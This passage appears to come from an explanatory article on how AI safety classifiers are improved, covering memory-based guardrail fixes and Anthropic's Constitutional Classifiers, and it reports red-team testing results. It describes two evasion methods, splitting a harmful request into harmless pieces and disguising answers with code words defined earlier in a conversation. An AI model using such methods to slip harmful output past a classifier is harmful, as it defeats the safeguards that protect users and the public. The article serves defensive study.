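Some systems leave the classifier unchanged and revise the information around it. *Persona Guardrail* mainly revises a written list of what users may be trying to do. *LiSA* (2026) stores users' corrections in a memory, which the guardrail uses when classifying new messages. Broad rules take effect only when enough reports support them, and narrow rules handle similar messages that need different answers. These repairs can be quicker than retraining, but people still have to report the failures and decide the right answers.

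More examples can't help a classifier that never receives the information it needs. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the company's earlier classifiers. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them back together. Others made the model disguise its answer to look harmless on its own.

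Suppose a harmful reply uses code words that the user defined earlier in the conversation, and the same text would be innocent in another conversation. A classifier that reads only replies receives identical inputs with opposite labels, so it must get one of them wrong, whatever its training data, loss weights or number of epochs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this with classifiers that read each reply together with the conversation before it. As with the Gemini probes, changing the design closed a gap that more training on the same inputs could not.

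Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system with more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. No attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. An attack that succeeded on only some of the questions would not have met this standard.
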